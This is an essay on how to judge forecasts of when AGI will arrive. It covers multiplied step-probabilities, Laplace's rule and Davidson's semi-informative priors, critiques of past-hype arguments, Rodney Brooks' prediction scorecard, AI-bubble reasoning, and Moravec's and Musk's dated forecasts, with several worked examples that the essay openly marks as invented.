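Alexander was answering the economist Tyler Cowen, whose post *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023) was about the danger of AI rather than when it would arrive. Cowen argued that nobody can foresee the results of AI, just as nobody at the start of printing or fossil fuels foresaw where they would lead. He recommended "radical agnosticism", which treats every specific scenario as unlikely, including human extinction. He added that destruction is easier to describe than a world that holds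 together, so the longer people argue about the future, the more pessimistic they become.

Alexander answered with the example of a hundred-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth. Nobody would know what it was going to do. Anyone could list a hundred possibilities, but that wouldn't make the chance of disaster 1%, because the possibilities aren't equally likely. A longer list would also make each one look less likely without changing anything about the ship.

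His summary of Cowen is a little unfair. Cowen expected great upheaval and supported AI safety work, some of which he had funded. He favored going ahead because he thought the stable period most living people had known was ending anyway, so society might as well get the benefits of AI. That is an argument about the alternatives, and it could be right even if the appeal to agnosticism is wrong.

Alexander's rule for total uncertainty, to give any statement a 50% chance, doesn't work for dates. Someone who gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving within five years and the same chance within fifty has implied that it can't arrive in the 45 years between. A forecaster needs some belief about timing, even a vague one, to give consistent probabilities for several deadlines.

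### Broad timelines

Ord's essay shows what taking the uncertainty seriously might look like. He argues that most people should have broad timelines, rather than short or long ones. Well-informed people disagree too much for anyone to be sure who is right, and most of them have broad forecasts themselves. Kokotajlo, who has a reputation for short timelines, thought 2028 was the most likely single year for AI to become at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, but he gave only a 27% chance that this would happen by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% range ran from 2027 to after 2050.

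Ord forecasts "transformative AI", which he loosely defines as AI that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress and could take over the world if it had the wrong goals. His median in March 2026 was 2038, with an 80% range from 3 to 100 years. The late end is about eight times as far away as the median and the early end is about a quarter as far away, so he allows more for long delays than for early arrival. He still gives about a one-in-five chance of arrival within five years.

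Ord draws conclusions that neither camp would reach alone. A government can't ignore the early dates just because later ones are also credible, any more than a mayor can ignore a 20% chance that the local volcano will erupt next year. But a book that needs five years to have an effect keeps about 80% of its expected value, because it has only a 20% chance of coming too late. Ord also thinks it would be a mistake to wait for experts to agree, because he doubts that the uncertainty will clear up before the events arrive.

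If experts will disagree until the event happens, their disagreement is a poor guide to how close it is. A broad forecast is a sensible prior, but the forecaster still needs evidence that would make her narrow or shift it.

### Multiplying the things that must go right

Some sceptics turn vague obstacles into numbers by listing every step an event requires and multiplying the probabilities. Ten steps at 80% each give an overall probability of 11%, which falls to 0.6% if each step is put at 60%.

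In 2023 Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders used this method in an Open Philanthropy essay contest and estimated a 0.4% chance of transformative AGI by 2043. They meant AI that can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less, a stricter definition than many. The last column below contains invented figures for someone moderately more hopeful about each step.

| Required step | Their estimate | A more hopeful guess |
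|---|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% | 80% |
| AGIs can learn faster than humans | 40% | 70% |
| Running one costs under $25 an hour | 16% | 50% |
| Companies build cheap, capable robots in quantity | 60% | 80% |
| Chip and power production grow massively | 46% | 70% |
| Regulation doesn't derail it | 70% | 85% |
| Delay caused by AI itself doesn't derail it | 90% | 95% |
| War doesn't derail it | 70% | 85% |
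| Pandemics don't derail it | 90% | 95% |
| Economic depression doesn't derail it | 95% | 97% |
| All ten | 0.4% | 10% |

None of the hopeful guesses is outlandish, but together they raise the answer 25-fold, because small disagreements that would hardly matter in a single estimate compound when the estimates are multiplied.

Yudkowsky's *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* describes three ways that multiplying the probabilities of successive steps goes wrong. People estimate later steps without assuming that the earlier ones succeeded, they leave out alternative routes, and they avoid very high probabilities, so a longer list always produces a lower answer. In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination, gave each 50%, and got 2%. When Trump had passed four of them, Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the other two,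 while prediction markets gave him a 74% chance of winning the nomination. He went on to win it.

Forgetting the earlier successes can make an enormous difference. Suppose there is an even chance that a technology is "easy", so that each of ten steps has a 95% chance, or "hard", so that each has a 25% chance. Each step considered alone has a 60% chance, and multiplying them gives 0.6%. The true chance that all ten succeed is

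$$\tfrac{1}{2}(0.95^{10}) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.25^{10}) \approx 30\%.$$

The first success is evidence that the technology is easy, which raises the chance of the second step to 80%. If each step succeeds, the chance rises to 90% for the third and 94% for the fourth. A forecaster who gives every step 60% is assuming that even nine successes in a row would not be evidence about the next step.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders knew about this problem. They estimated the probability of each step assuming the earlier ones had succeeded, and said their 46% for chips and power would otherwise have been far lower. Paul Christiano objected that the list still treated things that can make up for each other as separate requirements. Very efficient algorithms would make scarce chips less of a problem, and Christiano thought AI that automated research could speed up the remaining steps. He compared the method to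 putting the chance that the sum of five random quantities will be above average at 1 in 32, as if all five had to be above average, when the right answer is one half. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders replied that their conditional estimates already allowed for this, but readers can't easily tell whether they allowed for enough.

Multiplying the probabilities of steps can be sound. Jeff Kaufman defended the method in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* after Yudkowsky called his estimate for cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them) ridiculous. Kaufman had estimated the probability of each step given the earlier ones, and he knew of no plausible alternative route. Businesses use the same method to predict what share of visitors will buy something, and Kaufman says these estimates do much better than guessing the share directly. However, AGI forecasters lack the kind of data those businesses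 have from thousands of earlier visitors.

### The same method applied to flight

Suppose a careful sceptic had used this method in September 1901 to estimate the chance of powered flight within five years. The probabilities here are invented, and hindsight certainly influenced the choice of steps.

| Required step | Guess in 1901 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody gets reliable figures for wings | 60% | The Wrights measured model wings in a wind tunnel that autumn |
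| A manufacturer supplies a light enough engine | 70% | None would, so the brothers and their mechanic built one |
| Somebody designs an efficient propeller | 80% | The wing measurements helped them design it |
| Somebody solves balance and steering | 30% | They did so with the 1902 glider |
| A pilot learns to fly without being killed | 60% | They practised on the same glider |
| The experimenters keep going | 60% | They did |
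| All six | 4% | They flew in 27 months |

One success doesn't refute a 4% forecast, but the table shows how the method can go wrong even when each guess is reasonable. One step the forecast treated as required never happened, because there was another way to get an engine. The wind tunnel helped with both wings and propellers, and the glider helped with both control and practice, so the steps were much more likely to succeed together than multiplying their separate probabilities implied.

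The same sort of list would have given a low probability to nuclear-powered aircraft in 1950, and it would have been right.

### Keep a record of the surprises

An appeal to unknown unknowns could become evidence if researchers counted the surprises. At the start of each stage of a project, they would write down what they expected to happen and when. At the end, they would record each major surprise and how much time it added or saved. A sceptic could then cite the rate of surprises instead of just the fact that they happen.

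Suppose past projects averaged three major setbacks per stage when they were close to success and six when they were far from it, and that setbacks occur independently. A stage with three setbacks would have a likelihood ratio of about 2.5 and raise a forecast from 20% to 39%. A stage with six would have a ratio of about 0.3 and lower the forecast from 20% to 7%. These averages are invented, and finding real ones would take most of the effort. The stages would also need to be comparable, since a team that attempts less will run into fewer problems.

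Counting surprises alone might not be enough, because the Wrights' surprises didn't become rarer, but the delays they caused became shorter. The faulty air-pressure tables set them back a season, and the propellers took months. In late November 1903 a propeller shaft cracked at their camp in North Carolina. Orville took the train home to Ohio, made new shafts and was back on 11 December, six days before they flew.

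## Test appeals to past hype

In a study for Open Philanthropy of old AI forecasts, Muehlhauser (2016) discussed the common view that people have repeatedly over-hyped AI and that we should therefore correct today's forecasts. This view combines two claims, that past forecasters were unreliable and that the event is therefore far off. The first claim may justify ignoring such forecasters, but the second needs more evidence.

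Suppose someone gives AGI a 10% chance within ten years, then raises her estimate to 30% because many enthusiasts say it is close. Later she learns that enthusiasts have been saying so since the 1950s. She should go back to 10%, as with any argument she stops trusting. If she never believed the enthusiasts, she should stay at 10%. To go down to 3%, she would need evidence that enthusiasts are more likely to call AGI close when it is far off than when it is near. A list of failed predictions can't show that, because it contains no cases from the years just before AGI arrived.

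### What 95 predictions show

The best-known data on past AI forecasts are the 95 dated predictions that Armstrong and Sotala analysed in 2012. Two researchers had searched the literature back to 1950 and found 257 predictions, most of them undated. Armstrong reduced each dated prediction to a single year, taking the midpoint if the predictor gave a range. Gaps of fifty years between predictions were common, but 34 of the 95 put human-level AI 16 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Armstrong and Sotala mention a cynical explanation, that this distance is short enough to make a predictor's work seem relevant but too long for them to be proved wrong during their current career.

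Armstrong and Sotala also tested the Maes-Garreau law, which holds that people predict AI will arrive near the end of their own lives, just in time to save them from death. Kevin Kelly, an editor at *Wired*, proposed the law in 2007, influenced by Pattie Maes of MIT and the writer Joel Garreau. If it were true, you could learn more about the predictor's age than about AI from a predicted date. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the predictor's life expectancy for 55 predictions. Only 12, or 22%, fell within five years of the predictor's expected death. If the predictions had been spread evenly over the thirty years before and after that date, about 17% would have fallen in that range, so the data give the law little support.

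Only 15 of the 95 predictions had failed by 2012. In a cleaned-up version of the database, AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, the median date by which predictors thought AI more likely than not is 2037, so about half of these predictions can't have failed yet. The claim that "they have always said twenty years, and they have always been wrong" fairly describes some forecasters from the 1960s and 1970s, but not the whole collection.

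The early forecasters seem to have been unusually hopeful. AI Impacts (2015) found that all six predictions from before 1980 gave a wait shorter than the overall median of 30 years, which would happen by chance only 1.6% of the time. Predictions from before and after 2000 gave similar waits, but this isn't surprising, because most of the predictions came within twenty years of one another. The similarity is therefore weak evidence that forecasters predict the same wait whatever the year.

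### The misread column

Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts and non-experts made nearly identical predictions, and people have often cited this as proof that nobody knows anything about AI timelines. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, showed that the comparison rested on a mistake. The public spreadsheet recorded how each person had reached the prediction, with "expert authority" as one possible entry, but it didn't record whether the person was an expert. The number of predictions marked "expert authority" was 62, the same as the number of supposed experts in the paper. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had misread the spreadsheet.

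The "non-experts" therefore included experts who had given reasons for their dates. Hans Moravec, Ray Kurzweil, I. J. Good, Jürgen Schmidhuber and Rodney Brooks each appeared in both groups. Armstrong then regrouped an edited version of the data by occupation.

| Group | Predicted AI in 10–25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
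| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

Occupation makes a difference, although Armstrong warned that the data were "incredibly sparse". According to AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions*, people working specifically on AGI tended to be decades more optimistic than other AI researchers. They may know more, but people who expect AGI soon are also more likely to choose to work on it, and the database can't separate these explanations.

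The preference for 10 to 25 years remained after the correction in every group except "others", but it is weaker than the original result suggested. The original 36% was for a ten-year band, and the new 36% is for a fifteen-year band. Among other AI researchers, 27% of predictions fell in that band, compared with about 15% if the predictions under 75 years had been spread evenly. A preference like this is a reason to give less weight to anyone who says "about twenty years" without an argument, but it doesn't justify changing their estimate to fifty.

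### What another decade of failure is worth

Someone who sets the old forecasts aside can still point to the failures themselves. Issawiki's *Laplace's rule of succession argument for AI timelines* describes a version that uses only two facts: people have tried to build AGI for about 60 years, and they haven't succeeded. Under Laplace's rule, the chance of success within the next $r$ years, after $n$ years of failure, is

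$$P = \frac{r}{n + r + 1}.$$

After 60 years of failure to build AGI, the chance of success in the next decade is 10/71, or 14%. After 70 years, it is 10/81, or 12%, so ten more years of failure lower the forecast by only two percentage points. The calculation counts every year without AGI the same, however much hype there was.

The rule ignores what we already know about ambitious research projects, a serious flaw that makes even these figures too high. Before a project has had any failures, the rule gives it a 50% chance of success in the first year and a 91% chance within ten years. In *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession*, Tom Davidson points out that in 2003 the rule would have given the Gherkin, a London skyscraper finished that year, a 50% chance of collapsing within a year, even though we know new buildings rarely collapse.

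Davidson, in *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (2021), worked out a repair. His "semi-informative priors" keep the structure of Laplace's rule but replace the 50% with a more sensible chance for the first year, drawn from comparable technologies. If that chance is $1/M$, the formula becomes

$$P = \frac{r}{M + n + r - 1},$$

which is Laplace's rule when $M = 2$. By AGI, Davidson meant programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money. He thought $M$ was probably between 100 and 1,000, and his central figure was 300. Counting from 1956, when AI research began as a field, this gives a 2.7% chance of AGI in the decade after 60 failures and 2.6% in the decade after 70.

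A commenter on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a guide to Davidson's method, objected that AI research has no clear "first trial", so its probability is meaningless. But the probability does have a meaning, which people can disagree with, because it implies a median date. With $M = 300$, the chance of success within the first 299 years is one half, so choosing 300 amounts to saying that in 1956 you would have put the median about three centuries away.

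The forecaster also has to choose how quickly failures should change her estimate. Suppose she starts with a yearly estimate of 1 in 100 and sees 50 years of failure. On Davidson's preferred setting, her estimate falls to 1 in 150. If she had been very sure of her starting figure, it might fall only to 1 in 105. If she had thought AGI would turn out either very easy or nearly impossible, it could fall to 1 in 600, since the failures would have ruled out "very easy". An appeal to past failure is strongest for someone with that last belief, but few people who make the appeal say whether they hold it.

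Calendar years are a crude measure of effort, because far more people work on AI now than in 1960. Davidson therefore also counted trials by growth in researchers' total work and by growth in the computing used. Both are growing so fast that the next few years contain more trials than the same number of past years. This raised his central estimate for AGI by 2036 from 4% to 8% when he counted by research and 15% when he counted by computing. Weighing all of this, he put the probability at about 8%, with anything from 1% to 18% plausible.

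His most useful result for judging appeals to hype is that the failure to build AGI by 2020 was not strong evidence against building it by 2036. With $M = 300$, 64 years of failure lower the yearly chance of success only from 1 in 300 to 1 in 364. Within his framework, anyone who puts the chance of AGI by 2036 below about 5% must do so mostly because they believed, before research started, that AGI would take hundreds or thousands of years.

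Davidson's 8% is a prior, not a forecast for today, because he deliberately left out all evidence about how capable AI systems were and how fast they were improving. In 2021 he thought this made his figures for the next few years too high, because the best systems were so far from AGI. Since then, language models have started to write most of the software at leading AI companies and prove famous conjectures, so leaving out that evidence now probably makes the figures too low.

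### When the failures begin

Someone could start counting in 2000, roughly when a billion dollars could first buy as much computing as Davidson thought the brain might use. They could also start in 5000 BC, arguing that people have always tried to avoid work. The table shows the chance of AGI by 2036, as seen from the end of 2020, for several starting points.

| Chance in the first year | From 2000 | From 1956 | From 5000 BC, all years equal | From 5000 BC, years weighted by technological progress |
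|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 43% | 20% | 0.2% | 7% |
| 1/100 | 12% | 9% | 0.2% | 5% |
| 1/300 | 5% | 4% | 0.2% | 3% |
| 1/1,000 | 1.5% | 1.5% | 0.2% | 1.3% |

Counting every year since 5000 BC equally makes AGI look almost impossible because it assumes that a year of Bronze Age farming offered as good a chance of inventing AGI as a year of computer science. When Davidson weighted each year by its technological progress, the seven millennia before 1956 counted as about 139 modern years.

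The start date matters most to people who first expected a short wait, as the first row shows. In the last row, the choice between 1956 and 2000 hardly matters, because someone who expected a thousand-year wait learns little from a few decades of failure. So it makes sense to ask anyone who cites a long history of failure what they would have expected at the start.

### Which earlier hype counts

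The argument that "this has happened before" depends on what "this" refers to. One reference class is all technology hype, including flying cars, nuclear-powered aircraft and the internet. It contains many cases, most of which disappointed people, but few have much in common with AI. A narrower class is earlier AI booms, such as those of the 1960s and 1980s, which are more relevant but number only about two. After two failures, Laplace's rule would give the next boom a 25% chance of producing AGI. If you had initially given a typical boom a 1 in 20 chance, the same failures would lower your estimate to 1 in 22, or 4.5%. The failures barely change the second estimate, and the 25% comes mostly from the rule's unreasonable starting point.

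A third class contains claims like those people are making now, such as that language models will keep getting much better as companies train them with more computing power. This class has a very different record. The blog Planned Obsolescence reported that progress in language models surprised most experts in 2022 and 2023. The journalist Dylan Matthews had thought it a bad bet when several people he knew devoted their careers to AI in the 2010s, but in *The AI people have been right a lot* he concedes that the bet paid off more than he could have imagined. However, his examples include a co-founder of Anthropic, and journalists are less likely to hear about people whose bets failed. These successes are also only indirect evidence about when AGI will arrive, because they concern how much AI would improve and matter.

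Davidson had the same difficulty when he chose his first-year chance. The class with the best data was notable mathematical conjectures, but he thought it was the least relevant. About 1 in 170 of them were resolved each year, at least before AI systems began proving them. He thought the most relevant class was ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build. He listed 11 successes, with a median completion time of 75 years, but the list leaves out fields that are still trying. He combined several weak classes by judgement.

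A forecaster who averages several reference classes should notice how much the most favourable one affects the answer. Suppose, using invented figures, that technology hype in general suggests a 2% chance of AGI within five years, earlier AI booms suggest 5%, and recent claims about language models suggest 20%. If she gives the first class half the weight and the others a quarter each, her forecast is 7.25%, and more than two-thirds of it comes from the last class. To keep the forecast near 2%, she would have to explain why the recent record deserves almost no weight, which she can't do by adding more examples of old hype.

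### A sceptic who wrote down dates

Many people who appeal to past hype never say what they expect instead, but Rodney Brooks, a roboticist and co-founder of iRobot, has done so. On 1 January 2018 he published dated predictions about self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and human space travel, and he promised to score them every year until 2050. He dated most of them "no earlier than" a certain year, and others "by" a certain year or "not in my lifetime", which he defines as not before 2050.

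Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, concluded that his predictions had held up pretty well and that overall he had been "a little too optimistic". He had said that electric cars would not reach 30% of American car sales before 2027, which some readers in 2018 found absurdly gloomy. In 2025 the share was under 8.5%. He had also said that the next big thing in AI after deep learning would emerge between 2023 and 2027, and that somebody had already published papers on it. Language models fit that description, since the key paper dates from June 2017, but Brooks readily admits he had no idea they would be the next big thing.

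In the summer of 2026 he settled seven more predictions early, as he explains in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, leaving 19 open. One of the seven was that driverless taxis would not operate in 50 of the 100 biggest American cities before 2028. Waymo, the leading company, served five major cities in 2025 and planned to reach ten in 2026, so it would have to expand fivefold in 2027 to reach 50. This is a much better sceptical argument than "people have promised driverless cars before", because it would fail if Waymo were already in forty cities.

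His record has limits as evidence. A "no earlier than" prediction comes true whether the event arrives the day after the deadline, a century later, or never. At a constant hazard rate, a technology with a median wait of 20 years has a 71% chance of not arriving within ten. A sceptic could therefore predict "no earlier than 2028" for a long list of such technologies and be right about most without knowing which were close. His "by" predictions are riskier, and he has got some wrong, such as regular tourist flights to the edge of space by 2026.

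Brooks also scores his own predictions. He has a category called "hemming and hawing" for things that seem to have happened but not as their promoters promised. Waymo's cars have no driver, for example, but people in a control room help when the cars can't handle a situation. The distinction is reasonable, and he relaxed it to his own disadvantage when he scored the prediction about 50 cities. But readers who care about what a technology does rather than how it does it might score some entries differently.

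The list's most important limit is that it covers many machines that must cope with streets, staircases and frail elderly people, but nothing specifically about programming or mathematics, where AI advanced most in 2026. In January Brooks called coding assistants real progress in a "high impact, but narrow use field". His record is a good reason to distrust the dates companies give for household robots, but it is much weaker evidence about AGI that works entirely on computers. The success of his dated predictions also doesn't make his general remark that AI is at "peak popular hype" more precise.

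### Rules that are almost always right

Scott Alexander's 2022 essay on rules of thumb explains how a sceptic can build an excellent record without knowing anything about the case at hand. In one example, a security guard decides that every noise he hears is the wind. He is right 99.9% of the time, but a rock with "THERE ARE NO ROBBERS" written on it would be right just as often. In another, a futurist dismisses every new technology in the same way.

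In his longest example, a queen rules an island with a volcano that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of erupting each year. Honest vulcanologists study the lava and sometimes raise an alarm. Others secretly consult a rock inscribed with "THE VOLCANO IS NOT ERUPTING". The queen punishes false alarms and promotes the people who are always calm and nearly always right, until only followers of the rock remain. Five hundred years later the volcano erupts and kills everyone. At those odds, the rock has a 61% chance of being right every year for 500 years.

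Suppose honest vulcanologists notice something odd before half of all eruptions, and in 2% of other years. An alarm from them then has a likelihood ratio of 25, so it raises the chance of an eruption from 0.1% to 2.4%. About 98 of every 100 alarms would be false, but they would still be the queen's only useful information. When the vulcanologists see nothing odd, the chance falls to about 0.05%. When a follower of the rock says all is well, the chance stays at 0.1%, because he would say so whether or not an eruption was coming.

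Alexander's main worry is double counting. Someone starts out 99.9% sure that a new invention won't change everything, because inventions rarely do. She then consults experts who all say it won't, and becomes 99.999% sure. But if the experts were just applying the same rule, she has already counted it and should stay at 99.9%.

In *Rock is Strong*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied to each of the essay's examples. He doubted that many real rules are right 99.9% of the time, and he denied that the futurist would rank as the best forecaster if someone kept score. When one of the "impossible" events happens, a person who gave it almost no chance scores very badly.

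Whether Mowshowitz is right depends on the scoring rule. Suppose two of a hundred predicted upheavals happen, and one forecaster, standing in for the rock, gave each a 0.1% chance while another gave each 2%. A logarithmic score adds up $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened, so lower is better. The first forecaster gets 13.9 and the second 9.8, so the rock clearly loses. The Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between forecast and outcome, is 2.00 for the first and 1.96 for the second. Mowshowitz expected the futurist's Brier score to "explode", but it would hardly show the difference, and counting right and wrong answers wouldn't show it at all.

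He also thought that experts' agreement should usually count for something. If a rule is right 90% of the time and the experts appear to be copying it, they at least confirm that the case is the kind the rule was made for. This is a fair correction to Alexander, because an expert who says "this is ordinary hype" may have recognised features that an outsider would miss. A forecaster who was unsure which reference class to use should treat the experts' agreement as evidence about the class and count it once.

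Mowshowitz blamed the queen more than the vulcanologists, since she rewarded people for keeping her calm. He suggested that she work out how often alarms ought to go off and become suspicious if too many years pass without one. She could also have someone secretly dump strange-smelling material beside the volcano to see who reports it. A similar check for a sceptic about technology is to ask which much-hyped claims of the past ten years they accepted at the time. If they can't name any, their rejection of the latest one is very weak evidence against it, even if they turn out to be right.

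### An AI bubble

By 2026, people were making appeals to past hype in financial terms, arguing that AGI isn't close because AI is a bubble. The post *The future of alignment if LLMs are a bubble* argues that if language models were a quick path to AGI, "we'd certainly not be in a bubble", so if we are in one, they aren't a quick path.

People often support this by pointing to the size of the investments. *The Guardian*'s *‘We could hit a wall’* (2026) quotes David Cahn, a partner at the investment firm Sequoia Capital, who wrote that "nothing short of AGI" would justify the investments companies were proposing for the coming decade. If he is right, investors need AGI to get their money back, but they could still lose money if it arrives. Competition could drive prices down until nobody makes much profit, a company none of them had invested in could build it first, or AGI could arrive in six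 years when the loans are due in three.

Talk of a bubble is therefore almost no evidence about timing. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *When it all comes crashing down* (2025) notes that Jeff Bezos, Sundar Pichai and Sam Altman had all acknowledged a bubble while remaining optimistic about AI. Those views are compatible, since investors lost fortunes on internet companies in 2000 and the internet still changed most of the economy.

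An actual crash would be better evidence, but it wouldn't be decisive, because markets can also fall over interest rates or one badly run company. Suppose you think a crash within two years has a 50% chance if AGI is more than five years away and a 30% chance if it is closer. The ratio is 0.6, so a crash would lower a 20% forecast of AGI within five years to 13%. The cause of the crash would matter more than its size. If customers cancelled because AI agents couldn't do the work, that would be direct evidence about the technology, and you could have learned it from the customers before the market fell.

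A crash could also delay AGI by cutting off funding, as commenters pointed out in *If an AI financial bubble popped, how much would that change*. Testing this causal claim requires an estimate of how much a crash would slow progress. A commenter under *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws* projected that the models of 2031 might use 200 to 400 times as much computing as models did at the time, and that a bubble might reduce this by a factor of up to three. If computing grows 300-fold over five or six years, it triples about once a year, so losing a factor of three would set it back by about a year. The delay would be longer if researchers also left the field or companies permanently stopped building data centres.

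## Test arguments that the event is near in the same way

Hearing that an event is near should raise a forecast only if people say this less often when the event is far away than when it is near. Suppose a forecaster gives a technology a 20% chance of arriving within five years, and then learns that the people building it expect it soon. If she would hear this 70% of the time even with the technology more than five years off, the likelihood ratio can't exceed 1/0.7, or about 1.43, and her forecast can't rise above about 26%. To get from 20% to 50%, she would need an argument that turns up at most a quarter of the time when the technology is more than five years off.

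Four common arguments for a near date were all in use about AI by the mid-1970s.

One argument that the event is near is that progress is exponential. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalls drawing a chart in 1974 that showed the cost of a transistor had fallen a hundredfold every decade since 1950.

One argument that an event is near is that the people closest to it expect it soon. The same argument could have been made about human-level AI in the 1960s. Muehlhauser found that some of the earliest AI researchers, though not all, thought it might take only a couple of decades. In 1965 one of them, Herbert Simon, wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do.

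One argument that the event is near is that only details remain. John McCarthy, who founded Stanford's AI laboratory, held in the 1970s that existing computers lacked only the right programs. He joked that writing them would take two Newtons and three Einsteins, which at least gives a number for the missing insights.

One argument that the event is near is that people always underestimate the field. AI researchers already had an example in 1967, when a chess program at MIT beat Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who had been scornful about such programs, and they enjoyed bringing it up.

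Some versions of these arguments are harder to make far from the event. Insiders are often hopeful, so it is stronger evidence when people who used to be doubtful change their minds. In 2025 Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, described such a change. In 2016 one writer had needed 8,500 words to defend a greater than 10% chance of advanced AI by 2036, and opponents used to say there was no evidence it would come within thirty years. A commenter replied that the shift had happened mostly in tech circles, and that a room of leading computational physicists had recently laughed when asked whether AI could soon do their jobs. The commenter granted that the physicists may not have known the latest AI, but added that people in tech may not know how hard physics is.

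### What Moravec projected in 1988

Yudkowsky's dialogue has Hans Moravec predicting strong AI for about 2010 in his book *Mind Children*. Critics correctly replied that the book's date was about 2028.

In the comments on *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Paul Christiano traced the 2010 date to a sentence about hardware in Moravec's *Mind Children*. Moravec had written that if the trend continued, $10 million supercomputers would reach the necessary 10 trillion operations per second before 2010, and $1,000 personal computers would do so by 2030. Kokotajlo pointed to a section of the book headed "Human equivalence in 40 years". Kirkus Reviews (1988) quotes the book's opening line, that robots with human intelligence "will be common within fifty years". In *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Preface*, Moravec (1998) writes that *Mind Children* had scheduled "humanlike performance" for $10,000 computers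 in forty years, which removes most of the remaining doubt about the book's forecast.

He had a reason to wait for cheap computers, because he didn't expect anyone to give a roboticist a supercomputer. AI researchers had moved from shared mainframes to small machines of their own, so their computers stayed at about a million instructions per second for decades while prices fell. But the hardware arrived early. By 2004 Virginia Tech had connected 1,100 Macintosh computers, for about $6 million, into a machine that exceeded 10 trillion operations per second.

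The correction also changes the history of forecasts based on the brain. In 1988 Moravec gave a date of 2028, in 2001 Ray Kurzweil gave 2023, and in 2020 Ajeya Cotra gave 2052, so the predicted date became earlier and then later.

Moravec's own dates did recede, as he readily admits.

| When he made the forecast | What would run the humanlike program | Wait | Implied date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1978 | A crash project costing billions of dollars | 10 years | 1988 |
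| About 1980 | A multimillion-dollar supercomputer | 20 years | 2000 |
| 1988 | A $10,000 personal computer | 40 years | 2028 |
| 1998 | A $1,000 computer | 40 years | 2038 |

The date moved by fifty years in two decades, but much of that change comes from a roughly millionfold drop in the price he had in mind. In the 1970s he thought a trillion operations per second would be enough, and that a few billion dollars could buy them in about ten years. If that means $3 billion in 1988, and prices fall a hundredfold per decade, the same power costs $10,000 about 27 years later, in 2015. By 1988 he had also raised his estimate of the brain's speed tenfold, which adds another five years and gives 2020. So he could have moved from 1988 to 2020 mostly by giving up hope of a crash project, without becoming more pessimistic about the technology.

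### An exponential trend gives no date without a threshold

Yudkowsky has a half-serious law that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world falls by one point every 18 months. Even if the law were true, nobody could calculate a date from it, because nobody knows what the minimum is now. A trend in computing power can't be used to calculate a date either, until somebody estimates how much computing power the event requires and supports that estimate with a reason that doesn't come from the trend.

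If a quantity doubles every $T$ years, and the true threshold is $k$ times higher than the forecaster thought, the event comes later by

$$\text{delay} = T \log_2 k.$$

A tenfold error means a delay of $\log_2 10 \approx 3.3$ doublings. How much that matters depends on the speed of the trend.

| Trend | Doubling time | Delay from a tenfold error |
|---|---|---|
| Effective computing for AI, growing 10.7-fold a year | 3.5 months | 1 year |
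| Computing power at the rate Moravec assumed | 2 years | 7 years |
| Power per pound of steam engines, 1886–1901 | 5.8 years | 19 years |
| Anything that doubles every decade | 10 years | 33 years |

Moravec wrote in *Mind Children* that a thousandfold error would shift the arrival of fully intelligent machines by "a mere 20 years". Yudkowsky's imagined Moravec is more confident, and says that two tenfold errors in the same direction would shift it by only seven years or so. At the real Moravec's rate, they would shift it by about thirteen.

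His threshold did have independent support. He compared the retina with computer vision programs and estimated that matching its detection of edges and motion would take a billion operations per second. He scaled this up by the number of neurons and got 10 trillion for the whole brain. He later scaled by volume instead, because neurons in the brain tend to be larger than those in the retina, and got 100 trillion. This is a reasonable way to estimate how much a brain computes, but it doesn't establish that a program using that much computing power would be intelligent.

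Milestones can test a threshold before the main date. In 1998 Moravec matched future robots to animals with simpler brains, and predicted small robot vacuum cleaners for the home by 2005 and more capable, multipurpose "universal" robots by 2010. The vacuum cleaners arrived on time but the universal robots did not, so anyone relying on his method had reason by 2010 to push his later dates back. Moravec had already given a later date in his 1999 article *Rise of the Robots*, where he expected robot brains to start rivalling human intelligence by 2050.

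Fast growth in computation can keep a threshold error from changing the forecast date much, but only if the error is modest. The estimates of training computation in the biological anchors report range from $10^{24}$ to $10^{41}$ operations. Even at 10.7-fold growth a year, getting from the lowest to the highest takes more than sixteen years.

### "Next year" for self-driving cars

Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has been giving dates for self-driving cars since at least 2013. Hudson Labs (2026) compared his public forecasts from February 2019 onward with what Tesla later did. It lists eleven forecasts about self-driving and robotaxis from the first three years, and ten failed. The exception was a forecast, made eight days ahead, of a limited release of test software. Four of the failures show the pattern.

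| Forecast made | What Musk expected | Deadline | What Tesla had by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 | Drivers can sleep until they arrive | End of 2020 | Software that needed an attentive driver |
| April 2019 | A million robotaxis on the road | End of 2020 | None |
| April 2020 | Robotaxis in some markets | End of 2021 | None |
| January 2021 | Software more reliable than a human driver | End of 2021 | Software that still needed supervision |

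Musk also used the "only details remain" argument. In July 2020 he told an AI conference that Tesla was very close to full automation in all conditions, and that no fundamental challenges remained. He may have been right about the fundamental challenges and still years too early, because the details can be most of the work. As an invented example, a car might need rescuing once every 100 miles when it should need rescuing only once every million. A passenger on a smooth ten-mile trip couldn't tell it from a car that met that target. But it would have to become 10,000 times more reliable, which is 13.3 doublings. If its reliability doubled every six months, that would take more than six and a half years.

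His forecasts about factories were better. Tesla's Shanghai plant was making cars in volume by the end of 2019, as he had forecast, and production of the Model Y began months before his deadline. This fits Armstrong and Sotala's distinction between grind and insight, although he was late with plenty of ordinary products too.

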